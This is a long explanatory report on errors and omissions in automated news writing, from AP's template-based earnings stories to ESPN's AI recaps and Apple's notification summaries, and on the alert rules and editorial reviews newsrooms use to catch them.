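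Software can catch some wrong assumptions. It can store each share price with a record of which shares it refers to, and block comparisons between prices that refer to different shares. It can also check a quantity that a split doesn't change, such as the total value of the company's shares. Between 14 and 15 July 2015, the price of one Netflix share fell by 86%, from $702.60 to $98.13, but each old share had become seven, so the value of the whole company fell by only 2.2%. A program that calculated both changes could have detected the discrepancy and sent the story to an editor. These safeguards work only for assumptions that somebody has thought of, so a check for stock splits wouldn't catch an error caused by a quarter that lasted four months.

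### Was the Netflix sentence a confabulation?

To a reader, the sentence was much like a chatbot's confabulation. It was fluent and false, gave no sign of doubt, and appeared where the software lacked a fact it needed, namely that Netflix had split its stock.

The software produced the false figure differently, by applying a fixed rule to two real prices. Anyone with the same prices and a calculator can get the same 71%. Every blank in the template had a number to go in it, so the template had no gap to fill. If the story had also explained the fall, for instance by reporting that investors had lost faith in online video, that would have been an invention. AP's template had no phrase for such an explanation, so the story gave only the false figure.

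"Miscalculation" is therefore the fairer word, though it understates the error. It also suggests the right repair, which is to correct the rule that ignores splits. Engineers can then rerun the rule on the prices from July 2015 and confirm that it reports a rise of 101%. When a language model makes up a reason for a fall in the share price, engineers have no single rule to correct.

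## Important news that automated stories left out

An automated story can be accurate in every sentence and still miss the news. The software ranks only the facts in its data, using criteria that people set in advance and that can be very simple. *Automated Content Production* reports that the city editor at the Los Angeles Times decided Quakebot should cover every earthquake of magnitude 3.0 or more in the Los Angeles area. A story can therefore leave out an important fact because the data do not include it or because it ranks too low under the criteria.

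### A restructuring plan the template had no place for

On 1 August 2017 the sportswear company Under Armour announced its second-quarter results. AP's automated story, headlined "Under Armour reports 2Q loss", gave the loss as $12.3 million, or 3 cents a share, and added that the results "exceeded Wall Street expectations". All of this was true, but the story did not mention that Under Armour had also announced a restructuring with layoffs. Roush (2017), in *What can't be captured by a computer writing earnings stories*, quoted the business journalist Max Frumes, who had noticed the omission and said the company's shares fell 10% that day.

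Under Armour (2017) put its restructuring plan under the first heading of its press release, above the quarterly figures, and estimated that the plan would cost $110 million to $130 million. The company expected to earn 37 to 40 cents a share that year without the restructuring and 18 to 21 cents with it, a difference of 19 cents. The good news in AP's automated story was that the quarterly loss was 3 cents a share smaller than analysts had forecast.

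The press release did not give the number of job cuts, so even a program that read the whole release could not have reported it. A company spokeswoman supplied the figure of 277, according to Fortune's *Under Armour's Pain Continues* (2017).

Frumes also wrote that people who relied on AP's coverage would not have known about the restructuring, which was an overstatement. Before the stock market opened that morning, AP had published *Under Armour Lowers Outlook, Cutting About 280 Jobs*, which began with the job cuts. Its footer credited Automated Insights with "elements" of the text, so a reporter had probably built on the automated version. AP's longer story, *Under Armour To Cut Almost 300 Jobs, Launch Restructuring Plan*, added comments from the chief executive and a second analyst. Frumes was right about the automated text, but only readers whose news site carried that version alone would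 have missed the layoffs.

A year later, an automated story about the company, Fox Business' *Under Armour*, did mention restructuring. It reported a loss of 21 cents a share, or 8 cents "adjusted for restructuring costs". By then the restructuring had a cost that could be subtracted from the loss, and the template had a phrase for that adjustment. It still had nothing about what the company was restructuring or who had lost a job. The Associated Press' *Under Armour* (2025) gives the same kinds of facts, with an adjustment for unspecified "one-time gains and costs".

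### Writing the angle before the event

AP could have added a field and a sentence for restructuring plans, but companies make many other kinds of announcement, and each would need its own field and sentence. *When Reporters Get Hands-on with Robo-writing* (Thurman, Doerr and Kunert, 2017) reports the same objection from journalists who tried such software. Ten journalists from the BBC, CNN, The Sun, Thomson Reuters and Trinity Mirror attended workshops in London in May 2016. Each built a template in about two and a half hours, using data on employment, crime or Premier League football. The researchers watched from behind a one-way mirror and interviewed them straight afterwards.

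One BBC journalist complained that a template can't explain or question the figures "because you wrote it all before the numbers came out." Another doubted that anyone could write in advance about something they didn't expect. A data journalist at Trinity Mirror thought templates could cover many outcomes with enough work, but said this would be "very, very complicated."

A sports journalist at CNN gave the example of a match between West Ham and Manchester United earlier that month. A data feed for a Premier League match can contain 2,000 events, all of them on the pitch. The journalist thought the bigger news was a riot before the game, Manchester United's fading chance of reaching the Champions League, and West Ham's departure from its ground after 112 years. The data might hold only "10 per cent of the story". Software could cover some of the rest. A program with the league table can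 work out which teams can still qualify, and a designer could add a field for a ground's last match, but nobody could have known in advance that there would be a riot.

The workshop data also contained news that a simple template would have missed. London recorded 58,175 crimes in February 2016, down from 60,269 in January, and a template could have reported a fall of 3.5%. Two of the journalists noticed that February was two days shorter than January. The daily average had risen 3.2%, from about 1,944 crimes to 2,006.

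The study can't show how common these opinions are. The researchers invited 641 journalists, heard from 22 who were interested and picked ten for variety. Nine had never experimented with such software before, and all ten used a single product for a few hours. But the objection about writing angles in advance follows from how templates work, so it doesn't depend on how many journalists share it.

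AX Semantics, the company that worked on PollyVote's election texts, told Thurman and colleagues that its software could draw on stored background knowledge and detect missing or extreme data. The researchers replied that stored background was less likely to supply context from the day itself. For example, it could include the age of West Ham's ground but not news of that day's riot.

### Alex Morgan's last match

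A language model may still have this problem, even though it doesn't need angles written in advance. On Thursday 5 September 2024, the American sports broadcaster ESPN announced that it would use generative AI to write match recaps for the National Women's Soccer League and a lacrosse league. Alex Morgan, who had won two World Cups with the United States, announced her retirement the same day. She played her last match that Sunday, for the San Diego Wave against the North Carolina Courage.

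Morgan started as captain, had a penalty saved and left the field after 13 minutes, according to ABC News' *Alex Morgan says goodbye in San Diego to crowd of 26,500*. She was in tears as she took off her boots in the middle of the pitch, and the crowd gave her an ovation.

ESPN published its recap at 8:52 p.m. Eastern time. The sports media site Awful Announcing (2024) reported that the 215-word story covered the 4–1 defeat and the goals but never mentioned Morgan. The recap described San Diego's Kennedy Wesley as the standout player, although North Carolina's Malia Berkely had three assists. Fox Sports' conventional match report, *North Carolina Courage defeats San Diego Wave 4-1*, began with Berkely and the score but mentioned Morgan in its headline and second paragraph.

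ESPN's system worked from more than the score. ESPN said the system used "event data and/or transcripts". *ESPN scores with generative AI*, a case study by Accenture, the consultancy that helped build the system, lists box scores, play-by-play data, rosters, standings, schedule pages and audio transcripts "where available". Neither company said whether a transcript was available for Morgan's match. The table shows what the system probably received.

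| Fact about the match | Would the data include it? | Was it in the recap? |
|---|---|---|
| The score and the scorers | Yes | Yes |
| Morgan's saved penalty | Normally, in the play-by-play | Not with her name |
| Morgan's substitution after 13 minutes | Normally, in the play-by-play | No |
| Her retirement and farewell | Only in a transcript, if there was one | No |

Morgan's name was therefore almost certainly in the data, and the system left it out. If the system also had a transcript of the broadcast, the farewell was surely in it, and the only failure was in choosing what to include. Without a transcript, the system had no information about the retirement unless somebody added it, because a model trained before that Thursday could have learned that Morgan was famous but not that she was about to retire.

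Even the play-by-play data contained something odd, since captains rarely leave a match after 13 minutes unless they are injured. San Diego Wave FC (2024) explained in its own report that Morgan left then because she wore the number 13. No match feed would include that explanation, but a rule for flagging very early substitutions could have prompted an editor to look for one.

ESPN had promised that a human editor would review each recap for "quality and accuracy". Awful Announcing could not tell whether the editor had failed to notice that the recap left out Morgan or had thought the omission unimportant. ESPN added a mention of her at 8:59 the next morning, about 12 hours after publication. It had also published a separate article by one of its writers, Jeff Kassouf, about Morgan's farewell, but the link on the recap's page was in a side menu and easy to overlook.

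ESPN kept the service and extended it to college baseball, college softball and some professional basketball. In summer 2026 it published a basketball recap headlined "Rockets' Thornton sparks Nuggets to win", although the Rockets had beaten the Nuggets. According to Front Office Sports' *ESPN Blames Human for Headline Error in AI Article* (2026), ESPN blamed human editing and said an editor still read every article before publishing it.

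### When the alternative is no story

Human reporters also leave out news, especially when they write fast. Before automation, AP aimed to publish 130 words on a company's earnings within 15 to 20 minutes of the press release, its assistant business editor told Nieman Reports. So few words left little room for anything but figures. Still, a reporter reading Under Armour's release would have reached the restructuring before the quarterly results, and AP's own reporters led with the job cuts. Graefe's guide for Columbia Journalism Review described one automated AP story as containing "all the facts a journalist is likely to cover", but the one about Under Armour fell well short of that.

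A better defence is that many automated stories cover companies that reporters would have ignored. Simmons (2017) describes a study by Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu of 2,433 companies that had received no earnings coverage from AP before automation. They were fairly small, with a median market value of $250 million. Once AP's automated stories began, trading in a company's shares within two days of its earnings announcement rose by 11% on average. The shares also became easier to trade without moving their price. For these companies, an incomplete story was probably better than none.

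Omissions are more worrying because people apparently traded on the automated stories, even though these contained only public information. Blankespoor suspected that the readers were casual investors, who are less likely than professionals to have read the press release. AP kept lists of companies for its reporters to watch and sometimes had a reporter add a quotation to an automated story, but this mainly helped companies that already attracted attention. If a small company had announced layoffs with its results, the automated story might have been the only news coverage.

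ESPN defended its recaps on similar grounds. A spokesperson said in Front Office Sports' *ESPN Defends AI Game Coverage Amid Backlash* that the recaps would cover every match in the two leagues "for the first time" and free staff for features, analysis and breaking news. This argument is reasonable for an ordinary match, but it does little to excuse the recap of Morgan's farewell, which drew 26,516 people and which ESPN had already assigned to a writer.

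### Why checks miss omissions

Fact-checkers look for evidence that each sentence in a story is true, which doesn't reveal what the story left out. AP's Under Armour story would have passed a range check, a search for unfilled placeholders and a comparison of every figure with the data feed. To find what was missing, a checker would have to start with the day's events and decide which belonged in the story. That is much harder to automate, because almost everything that happens at a company or a football match can safely be left out.

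Editors face the same difficulty. *Automated Content Production* points out that automation requires them to look for missing data and context instead of typing errors. They can't find these omissions from the draft alone. Anyone who followed women's soccer knew about Morgan's retirement, but an editor working through recaps of several sports might not have. Major League Soccer published some match recaps without an editor's review in 2025, according to Front Office Sports' *MLS Publishes Unchecked AI-Generated Game Recaps*.

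Omissions also seldom lead to corrections. News organisations often correct false statements because the people or companies concerned complain, but a company has little reason to complain that a story left out its layoffs. ESPN did change its recap, but only after public criticism. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the omission as *ESPN's AI Coverage Overlooks Alex Morgan in Her Final Match Recap*. The same omission about a less famous player's last match would probably not have been corrected or listed.

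The practical way to find an omission is to compare the story with another account of the same event. For earnings stories, software could do this crudely by checking whether the story covers each main heading in the press release. Under Armour's first heading was "Restructuring Plan", so this check would have caught the omission. Another clue was that the company's shares fell more than 5% before the market opened, even though it had beaten forecasts. Under Armour had also lowered its sales forecast, so the fall alone could not have identified the missing news, but it was reason enough for a reporter to read the release. For a small company whose shares rarely trade, the price might not move, and the press release might be the only other account.

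## How newsrooms flagged unusual cases and held stories for an editor

Several newsrooms arranged for a person to see unusual cases before publication or soon after. Some wrote rules that alerted reporters when a figure passed a limit. The Associated Press kept lists of companies whose results needed a reporter's attention, and other newsrooms had an editor approve every draft. These safeguards work only if the right cases reach a person who looks at them carefully.

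### Impossible scores and unexpected results at the Washington Post

The Washington Post introduced its newswriting program, Heliograf, at the Rio Olympics in August 2016. The program took data from the International Olympic Committee and filled templates with medal winners, each country's medal count and the day's schedule. Its developers also set limits for the scores. If a score was too far outside them to be possible, even as a world record, the program sent a message to an internal Slack channel and a reporter looked into it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Washington Post bot gets a floor exercise in Rio* (2016).

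Like a rule against earthquakes dated in the future, these limits block only impossible scores, not true records, so the alerts seldom waste a reporter's time. But they miss any false score that an athlete could have achieved. If the feed had swapped the gold and silver medallists in a swimming race, both times would have looked ordinary, and the template would have named the wrong winner. News outside the scores, such as a failed drug test, would not have triggered an alert either.

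For the American elections that November, the Post used Heliograf to cover 435 races for the House, 34 for the Senate and 12 for governor. This time the alerts were meant to find news. Mullin (2016) reported before the vote that the program would send reporters a Slack message "when incumbents are lagging and races are called". A year later, Digiday's *The Washington Post's robot reporter has published 850 articles* said Heliograf had alerted the newsroom when results began to move unexpectedly, which gave reporters time to prepare their coverage. The results were presumably correct, so there was no reason to stop the automated story, and the reporter's job was to add what the template couldn't, such as why the incumbent was losing.

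Most incumbents win, so a lagging incumbent is a reasonable sign of an upset, but it can be a false alarm, such as when the first votes counted come from areas that favour the challenger. A race without an incumbent can't trigger the rule. The biggest upset of that night, Donald Trump's victory, came in such a race, although Heliograf's stories covered only races for Congress and governor.

The Post later gave "unusual" a numerical definition. Its Lead Locator, a tool for the 2020 election, searched a file of about 190 million registered voters for counties that might be worth a reporter's visit. Diakopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Location-Based News Leads for National Politics Reporting*, explain that it measured how far a county's turnout, for example, was from the average:

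z = (county's value − average) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the values are spread. The tool usually printed a point on its tip sheet if the score passed 1.0. If the values follow a bell curve, about 32% of them lie more than one standard deviation from the average, which would be about 31 of Iowa's 99 counties. That is reasonable for a list of ideas that reporters browse, but a third of all stories is too many to hold for an editor. A threshold of 3 would hold only about 0.3% of stories, but it would miss moderate surprises.

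Diakopoulos and colleagues also proposed, but had not yet built, a score for values that break a known relationship, such as a county whose voters are politically active but donate little. An earnings program could use the same idea to flag a company that misses forecasts while its share price jumps, a combination that is odd even if neither number is extreme. Such a rule might have caught AP's 2015 Netflix error.

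### Publishing with an alert, or not publishing

The Swedish site Klackspark covers six men's and four women's divisions of local football in the province of Östergötland. Its software alerted a reporter to a girl who had scored ten goals, and the reporter telephoned her. When *Automated Content Production* described the system, the site had fourteen sports reporters to follow up such alerts.

The site publishes the match report without waiting for the reporter. This suits the site because most of its surprising results are correct, but if somebody had typed 10 instead of 1, readers could have seen the wrong figure before anyone caught the error by telephone.

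The Norwegian News Agency did the opposite and published no automated stories about exceptional matches. This keeps that kind of typing error from reaching readers, but it also delays true reports until somebody writes them. The agency's sports editors tested at least 70 or 80 versions of the program before it went live, so they had many chances to think about odd matches. But neither newsroom's rules could detect anything outside the match data, such as the riot before West Ham's match.

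AP has a check for wild anomalies in its earnings data, such as a 90% fall in a share price, and a way to alert an editor. If 90% was the actual limit, the check would have let through the false Netflix story, which reported a fall of 71%. *Automated Content Production* also suggests that a hacker could change a company's profit-per-share figure so that the company appeared to beat forecasts, and then trade on the resulting story. A change of a few cents might be enough, and a limit on extreme values would not catch it.

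A limit can also discard a case without alerting anyone. Quakebot covered only earthquakes inside a set area, and the Los Angeles Times had to extend that area after it missed a noticeable earthquake far out in the Pacific. Heliograf's Olympic rule, by contrast, alerted a reporter to cases that the template could not handle.

### AP's lists of exceptions

AP chose many of its exceptions by company, before any results came out. The Verge's January 2015 article *AP's 'robot journalists' are writing their own stories now* gives the size of each group.

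| Group | Companies | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Never automated | 10 | Reporters covered the results themselves |
| Automated, with added reporting | 120 | A reporter updated the story or wrote another |
| Automated and monitored | 180 | Someone decided whether a follow-up was needed |
| Automated only | About 2,700 | No planned follow-up |

The ten included the banks Citigroup and Wells Fargo, whose results AP considered too nuanced for a template. Apple, Google, Coca-Cola and American Airlines were among the 120. AP revised the lists every quarter.

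This safeguard listed companies by name, so it could work even when the data had no field for the unexpected event. A reporter following up on Coca-Cola's results would probably see layoffs announced in the press release, even if the template had no place for them. AP's reporters covered the job cuts at Under Armour in 2017, so that company may well have been on one of the lists.

The lists did not include the other 2,700 companies, however unusual their news. The 120 and the 180 add up to 300, roughly the number of companies AP covered before automation. People therefore gave some attention to about as many companies as before, and nearly all the additional stories went out without any. By about 2018, AP was producing some 3,700 automated earnings stories a quarter, and its reporters covered about 100 companies thoroughly, AP's Lisa Gibbs told Depp in *AI Promising More, Better Reporting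 From AP*.

AP had started more cautiously. From July to October 2014, people handled every automated story, recorded the errors and sent them to Automated Insights to correct. "The tap isn't fully open yet," managing editor Lou Ferrara said in Poynter's *AP's robot-written stories have arrived*. In October, AP began sending the stories out without human intervention. A trial like this finds errors that are common enough to appear within a few months. The Netflix error, which required a stock split and an earnings report on the same day, came about nine months after the trial ended. Philana Patterson, who oversaw the project, said in Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom* that "even then you might not think of every variable."

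Once the system was running, AP relied on spot checks, monitoring and maintenance of the data. An editor on the breaking news desk tracked events such as stock splits and moves of company headquarters. *Automated Content Production* reports Gibbs's estimate that this took about two hours of staff time a month, or about six seconds a story at 3,700 stories a quarter. This is a quick way to handle changes that AP already knows about, and a correct record of stock splits would directly address the cause of the Netflix error.

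Spot checks are better at finding faults in a template than at finding rare events. At RADAR, a British project that produces local versions of stories from public data, four writers can make fifteen templates a week, and each template can generate 250 stories. People check about one story in ten. If they chose 25 of the 250 at random, the first check would probably reveal a fault that affects every version. But if an unusual local event had made five versions misleading, the chance that the sample would include at least one of them is about 41%. If only one version were misleading, the chance would be 10%.

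### How many held stories deserve it

A rule that holds unusual stories for an editor will also hold some ordinary ones. Suppose an agency generates 3,000 earnings stories in a quarter, and six of them concern something unusual. The rule holds five of the six and misses the other, which is published without review. It also wrongly holds 1% of the 2,994 ordinary stories, or about 30. Only about 14% of the stories it holds are therefore unusual.

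The rule passes 99% of ordinary stories and catches 83% of unusual ones, but most of its holds are false alarms because there are 499 ordinary stories for every unusual one. The next table compares it with a stricter rule, which requires stronger evidence to hold a story, and a looser one. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Rule | Unusual stories held | Ordinary stories held | Share of holds justified | Editor's time at five minutes each |
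|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 of 6 | 3 (0.1%) | 50% | 30 minutes |
| Middle | 5 of 6 | 30 (1%) | 14% | About 3 hours |
| Loose | 6 of 6 | 150 (5%) | 4% | 13 hours |

Changing from the middle rule to the loose one catches one more unusual story and delays 120 more ordinary ones. That is worthwhile only if publishing the unusual story unchecked would do more harm than the 120 delays. This may be true for local football, because a match report loses little value in an hour, but it is almost certainly not true for headlines on traders' terminals. Reuters uses double and triple redundancy for such headlines, so backup systems can take over if one fails, and in some cases the last backup is a person. This protects against a breakdown, but two systems that receive the same wrong number will probably produce the same wrong headline.

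Three hours of work a quarter is not much for an agency. False alarms do more harm by making the editor less attentive. With the middle rule, six out of seven held stories are ordinary, and there is a 44% chance that the first five holds are all false alarms. After five false alarms in a row, the editor reasonably expects another and may glance at the next story instead of opening the press release. If the editor lets through two of the five unusual stories held for this reason, the newsroom stops only three of the six. An attentive editor using the strict rule would also have stopped three, with 27 fewer ordinary stories delayed.

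Newsrooms can make alerts easier to judge by including the reason for each one. Lead Locator's tip sheets listed for reporters what made each county stand out. An editor can deal more quickly with a message that a company's profit per share is fifty times last year's than with one that only calls the story "unusual."

### Drafts that wait for approval

Some newsrooms have an editor approve every story, so they don't need a rule to select the unusual ones. The Los Angeles Times did this for Quakebot, and ESPN does it for its recaps. In Ohio, Cleveland.com and the Plain Dealer use a version of this process for articles drafted by a language model. A reporter gives notes to an "AI rewrite specialist", who turns them into an article with an in-house version of ChatGPT. The specialist and the reporter then both check it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI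 Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026).

The newsroom has found that the model's most common errors are in quotations. Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the work, said errors sometimes came up but none had reached publication. Her account, like AP's error rates, leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Still, the reporter did the interviews and knows what people said, an advantage that Quakebot's procedure lacked.

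An editor who reads every draft carefully should catch more than any rule, because a person can notice a problem that nobody foresaw. Automation bias, the tendency of a human reviewer to accept a machine's output without checking it, weakens this safeguard. In the illustrative quarter, an editor who approved all 3,000 stories without reading them would be right 2,994 times. Each quick approval that causes no trouble makes a careful check of the next draft seem less necessary. A long run of good drafts can therefore make an editor careless about stories that carry no warning, just as too many false alarms can make an editor careless about warnings.

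The editor who approved Quakebot's reports of three earthquakes that hadn't happened in 2015 trusted the program in this way. Even conscientious editors are likely to make this mistake when drafts are easy to approve and nearly always right. An editor also needs another source to check a draft properly, and finding one takes longer than clicking a button.

In February 2026, a reporter at the technology site Ars Technica wanted quotations from a blog post. According to Techdirt, the blog blocks AI programs, so Anthropic's Claude returned an error. The reporter then tried ChatGPT, which gave a fluent answer with invented quotations and no warning. He was ill and tired and did not check them carefully enough, and Ars Technica had to issue a retraction. Claude's error message was a reason to open the blog himself, but he took it as a technical obstacle.

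Employers can make automation bias worse by overstating how reliable a tool is. Journalists at the American newspaper company McClatchy have been told that its AI tool, the Content Scaling Agent, "does not add, change, or invent facts", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026). A reviewer who believed that would have little reason to check the tool's output against the source.

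A newsroom could measure how often an editor misses errors by adding a few drafts with deliberate mistakes to the queue and counting how many the editor stops. That count would be more informative than an editor's statement that no error has got through.

### Second models and quick checks in Norway

*I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) gives a detailed account of current practice in Norway. Christoph Trattner asked three news organisations how much work it takes for a person to check AI output. None of them had measured it, so the times are editors' estimates. Trattner discloses ties to all three organisations, so he is not a neutral observer. He directs a research centre at the University of Bergen that receives funding from two of them, the media group Schibsted Media and its regional newspaper Bergens Tidende. He is preparing a grant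 application with the third, a small local newspaper called Fjell-Ljom.

At VG, Norway's largest newspaper and also part of Schibsted, an AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day. A second model checks the suggestions. In October 2026 it rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks the suggestions that pass, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

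At that rate, the second model would reject about 33 attempts a day at VG alone. An editor would soon lose patience with checking that many held stories, but a rejection by software takes up no journalist's attention. A newsroom can therefore accept many more false alarms from a second model than from a rule that sends stories to a person.

The rejection rate does not show how accurate the second model is. The rate might be high because the first model makes many mistakes or because the second rejects a lot of good work, and it excludes errors that both missed. Both models may make the same mistake, just as three of ShakeAlert's sensors gave false readings after one communications failure. Journalists may also check less carefully if they know a model has already approved the text.

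Bergens Tidende does not currently allow AI to write its news stories, but it uses AI to write a short version of each finished story. Its own reporters publish 15 to 20 stories a day. The reporter spends between a few seconds and a couple of minutes checking the short version, and an editor then spends another minute or two on it. Writing the short version by hand would take the reporter three to five minutes. Even the slowest check is therefore quicker for the reporter than writing, but little time is saved overall if the editor's review is an extra step.

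The newspaper's development editor guesses that about one in ten short versions needs a fix, or about two a day. Usually the grammar is clumsy or the version leaves out what the reporter considers the most important point. The editor said hallucinations almost never occur and that, as far as the newspaper knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way.

Checking for missing points matters most when the news is unusual, and the reporter is well placed to do it because they have just written the full story. No reporter could make this check for the 2,700 companies that AP covered only with automated stories, because the automated text was the original story.

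Trattner compares the newsroom with offices, where the person checking AI output often did not do the work and has to find out what a correct answer would be. In one survey of 3,200 employees at large companies, rework took up nearly 40% of the time AI saved. The comparison is loose because office documents are often much longer than a news summary.

An employee in Schibsted's AI unit said hallucinations were "surprisingly common", a less favourable account than the one from Bergens Tidende's editor. The employee was talking about AI-generated content in general, and the editor about summaries of finished articles. Trattner points out that the narrower task may cause fewer errors, or the reporters may be quicker to catch them.

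In *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* ("The newsroom must own the workflow, not just the test") (Vold, 2026), Fjell-Ljom's editors reported that they had tried AI on hundreds of pieces of work since January 2026, including summaries, press releases and drafts. When they asked a model to summarise meeting minutes that contained no quotations, it several times made some up. Their content was not exactly wrong, but nobody had said the words. Adding a step in which the model checked the quotations in its own answer reduced the problem.

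A fixed rule could do much of the checking for exact quotations. Software can search the minutes for each quoted sentence and hold the text if it finds no match. This would also stop some legitimate quotations, such as those in which an editor had corrected a spelling mistake, but it would reliably catch invented ones. Vold says Fjell-Ljom prefers fixed rules to generative AI wherever they can do the job.

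The newspaper also decided in advance that a person must make the final decision in tasks that need journalistic judgement or an assessment of sources, and in those where an error would have serious consequences. It runs its models on its own computer, so a model doesn't change unless the newspaper replaces it. The editors admit they have not yet built a set of tests to repeat whenever they change a model or its instructions. Until they do, they can't be sure a check that worked with one model will work with the next.

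Other Norwegian newsrooms may be doing worse. Håvard Wannebo, who advises local newspapers on AI, told Silvola (2026) that he had seen serious cases of misuse or error on his visits (*KI-mentorene har rundet 60 redaksjoner*, "The AI mentors have visited 60 newsrooms"). The organisations that answered Trattner's questions had all thought about how to check AI output, so their estimates probably don't represent the whole industry. Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* describes newsrooms where journalists use tools such as ChatGPT without any formal policy or oversight, often because they lack the resources.

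### Preventing errors or correcting them

A newsroom can also publish first and correct mistakes later. Bloomberg News started adding AI-generated summaries to its articles in January 2025. By the end of March, a web search turned up at least 20 stories whose summaries had to be removed after publication, according to The Washington Times (2025). That account doesn't include the total number of summaries published, so an error rate can't be calculated from it. Bloomberg had said its experts evaluated the summaries to refine the model. That can improve later summaries, but readers may already have seen the wrong ones.

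Checks before publication can also fail. Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that The Daily Beast, an American political tabloid, tried using AI to write 150-word summaries of news stories, and that an error got through despite its guardrails.

Whether to hold a story for an editor depends partly on how long the check takes and how much harm a false story could do before it is corrected. Traders can act on a false headline within seconds, so a correction ten minutes later may be too late, but a ten-minute check would make the headline useless to them. In an ordinary match report, a delay or a short-lived error does little harm. A false earthquake report can frighten many people, and an editor can catch it by quickly checking whether anyone felt shaking.

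Correction works better for template systems than for language models, because repairing a template rule also fixes every later story. Removing a language model's bad summary fixes only that summary, and the model may make a different mistake in the next one.

Correction also depends on somebody noticing the error, which is less likely in a story about a small company. AP assigned no reporter to those stories under its lists, so checks before publication are most useful there. Automatically checking each draft against the company's press release would probably help more than adding another editor with a queue of drafts.

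## How language models misreport surprising news when they write or summarise

Comparing a draft with its source is even more useful when a language model wrote the draft, because the model can change a fact that the source gave correctly.

### How an unusual fact becomes a usual one

A language model writes text one piece at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for every possible next piece, picks one of the likelier ones, and repeats this with the longer text. The probabilities depend on the source and on patterns the model learned in training. The source and the patterns usually favour the same words for routine news. When the news is unusual, they can favour different words, and the model sometimes writes the ones that fit the patterns rather than the source.

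Multiplying odds, as with the earthquake alerts, gives a rough picture of how these errors arise. Suppose a source reports that a famous player has won a semi-final, and the model is about to write either "reached the final" or "won the championship". On its own, the source would make the true phrase 20 times as likely as the false one, but the false phrase was four times as common in the training text about this player. The odds are then 20 ÷ 4, or 5 to 1, in favour of the true phrase. A model that picks phrases in proportion to their probability would write the false one in one case out of six. If the false phrase had been 40 times as common in training, the odds would be 2 to 1 against the true one. These numbers are invented, and real models do not separate the effects of the source and the training text so clearly.

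One error can also lead to others, because the model calculates the next words from text that now includes the mistake. If it has wrongly written "won the championship", a sentence about the trophy becomes more likely and a mention of the coming final less likely.

When a value is missing from the source, a language model's wording depends almost entirely on patterns it learned in training. Where LedeAI's template printed a label for a missing mascot, the model could insert a common mascot. It could also leave the mascot out or write that the data did not include one, so filling the gap is a tendency that training and instructions can reduce.

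### Apple's summaries of news alerts

In December 2024 Apple launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in Britain. One feature condenses an iPhone user's missed alerts into a single message. On 13 December, 48 hours after the launch according to TechSpot, it produced a false headline from BBC News alerts about Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence botched a notification summary about Luigi Mangione* gives the wording. Other false summaries appeared before and after this one.

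| What the news organisation reported | What Apple's summary said |
|---|---|
| BBC: news about Mangione, who was under arrest and had not shot himself | "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" |
| New York Times: the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister | "Netanyahu arrested" |
| BBC: Luke Littler won his semi-final at the world darts championship | "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship" |
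| BBC: the openness of João Lucas Reis da Silva, a gay Brazilian tennis player, had an impact on his sport | "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay" |

Ken Schwencke, the journalist who created Quakebot, spotted the Netanyahu error, according to Willison (2024). The BBC reported in *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* that both sports errors appeared on 3 January 2025.

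Apple did not explain how the errors arose, but three of them fit the account above. The Littler summary kept the player, the tournament and the victory, and omitted only the stage of the competition. The Netanyahu summary omitted the word "warrant". In each case the missing word distinguished the news from a more familiar kind of event, and a summary of a few words has little room for it. The Nadal summary seems to combine two sources. "Brazilian" came from the BBC's story, while Nadal, who is Spanish and far more famous than Reis da Silva, probably came from the model's training, unless another alert in the same group mentioned him. The Mangione error is harder to explain. News stories about gunmen often end with the gunman shooting himself, and the model may have repeated that pattern, but this is a guess.

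Littler did win the final that evening, so anyone who checked the summary the next day would have found nothing wrong with it, even though it was a guess when it appeared.

The BBC could not have caught these errors before readers saw them, because Apple's software wrote the summaries on each phone. It used the alerts that had arrived there, so most users probably received a unique summary. A newsroom that publishes its own automated stories can check them before publication. Apple did not disclose how many complaints it received, so nobody outside the company can calculate an error rate. The other two items in the Littler message, about South Korea and flu, were accurate.

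The BBC complained in December. Apple did not reply until January, when it promised an update to make clearer that AI had written the summaries. Critics objected that a label would not make them true. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reported that, after another error in a summary of Washington Post news, Apple switched the feature off for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its software. Axios' *Apple pauses AI-generated news alerts after headline notification errors* (2025) dates the decision to 16 January. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, said the feature should not return until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines, although no human news desk meets that standard either.

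The summaries returned in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025. Users now had to opt in to them for news apps, and saw a warning in red that summarising might change a headline's meaning, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*. Heise's *AI summaries reactivated* soon reported more strange examples, but the public release of iOS 26 kept the feature. The warning is accurate, but it applies equally to every summary and does not flag those about surprising events, so readers still have to open every story to find a false summary.

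Apple's summariser also filled gaps in a larger test by AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates algorithms. *On-Device Foundational Biases*, published in February 2026, reports how the model summarised texts that deliberately left something open. In 70,000 workplace scenarios, the text did not settle whom a pronoun referred to, but 77% of the summaries assigned it to a particular profession, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes. In 900 other social scenarios, the model invented an association 15% of the time, and 72% of those inventions were stereotypical. Stereotypes are learned expectations about what is usual, so the model was filling gaps with what it had learned was usual.

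Google's Gemma3-1B, a model about a third of the size, invented associations in only 6% of the same social scenarios. The Decoder reports that 59% of those associations were stereotypical. Apple's high rate was therefore not an inevitable result of making a model small enough to run on a phone. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* says the researchers reached Apple's model through the interface for outside app developers. They also made their texts deliberately ambiguous, so the percentages do not estimate how often ordinary news alerts contain errors.

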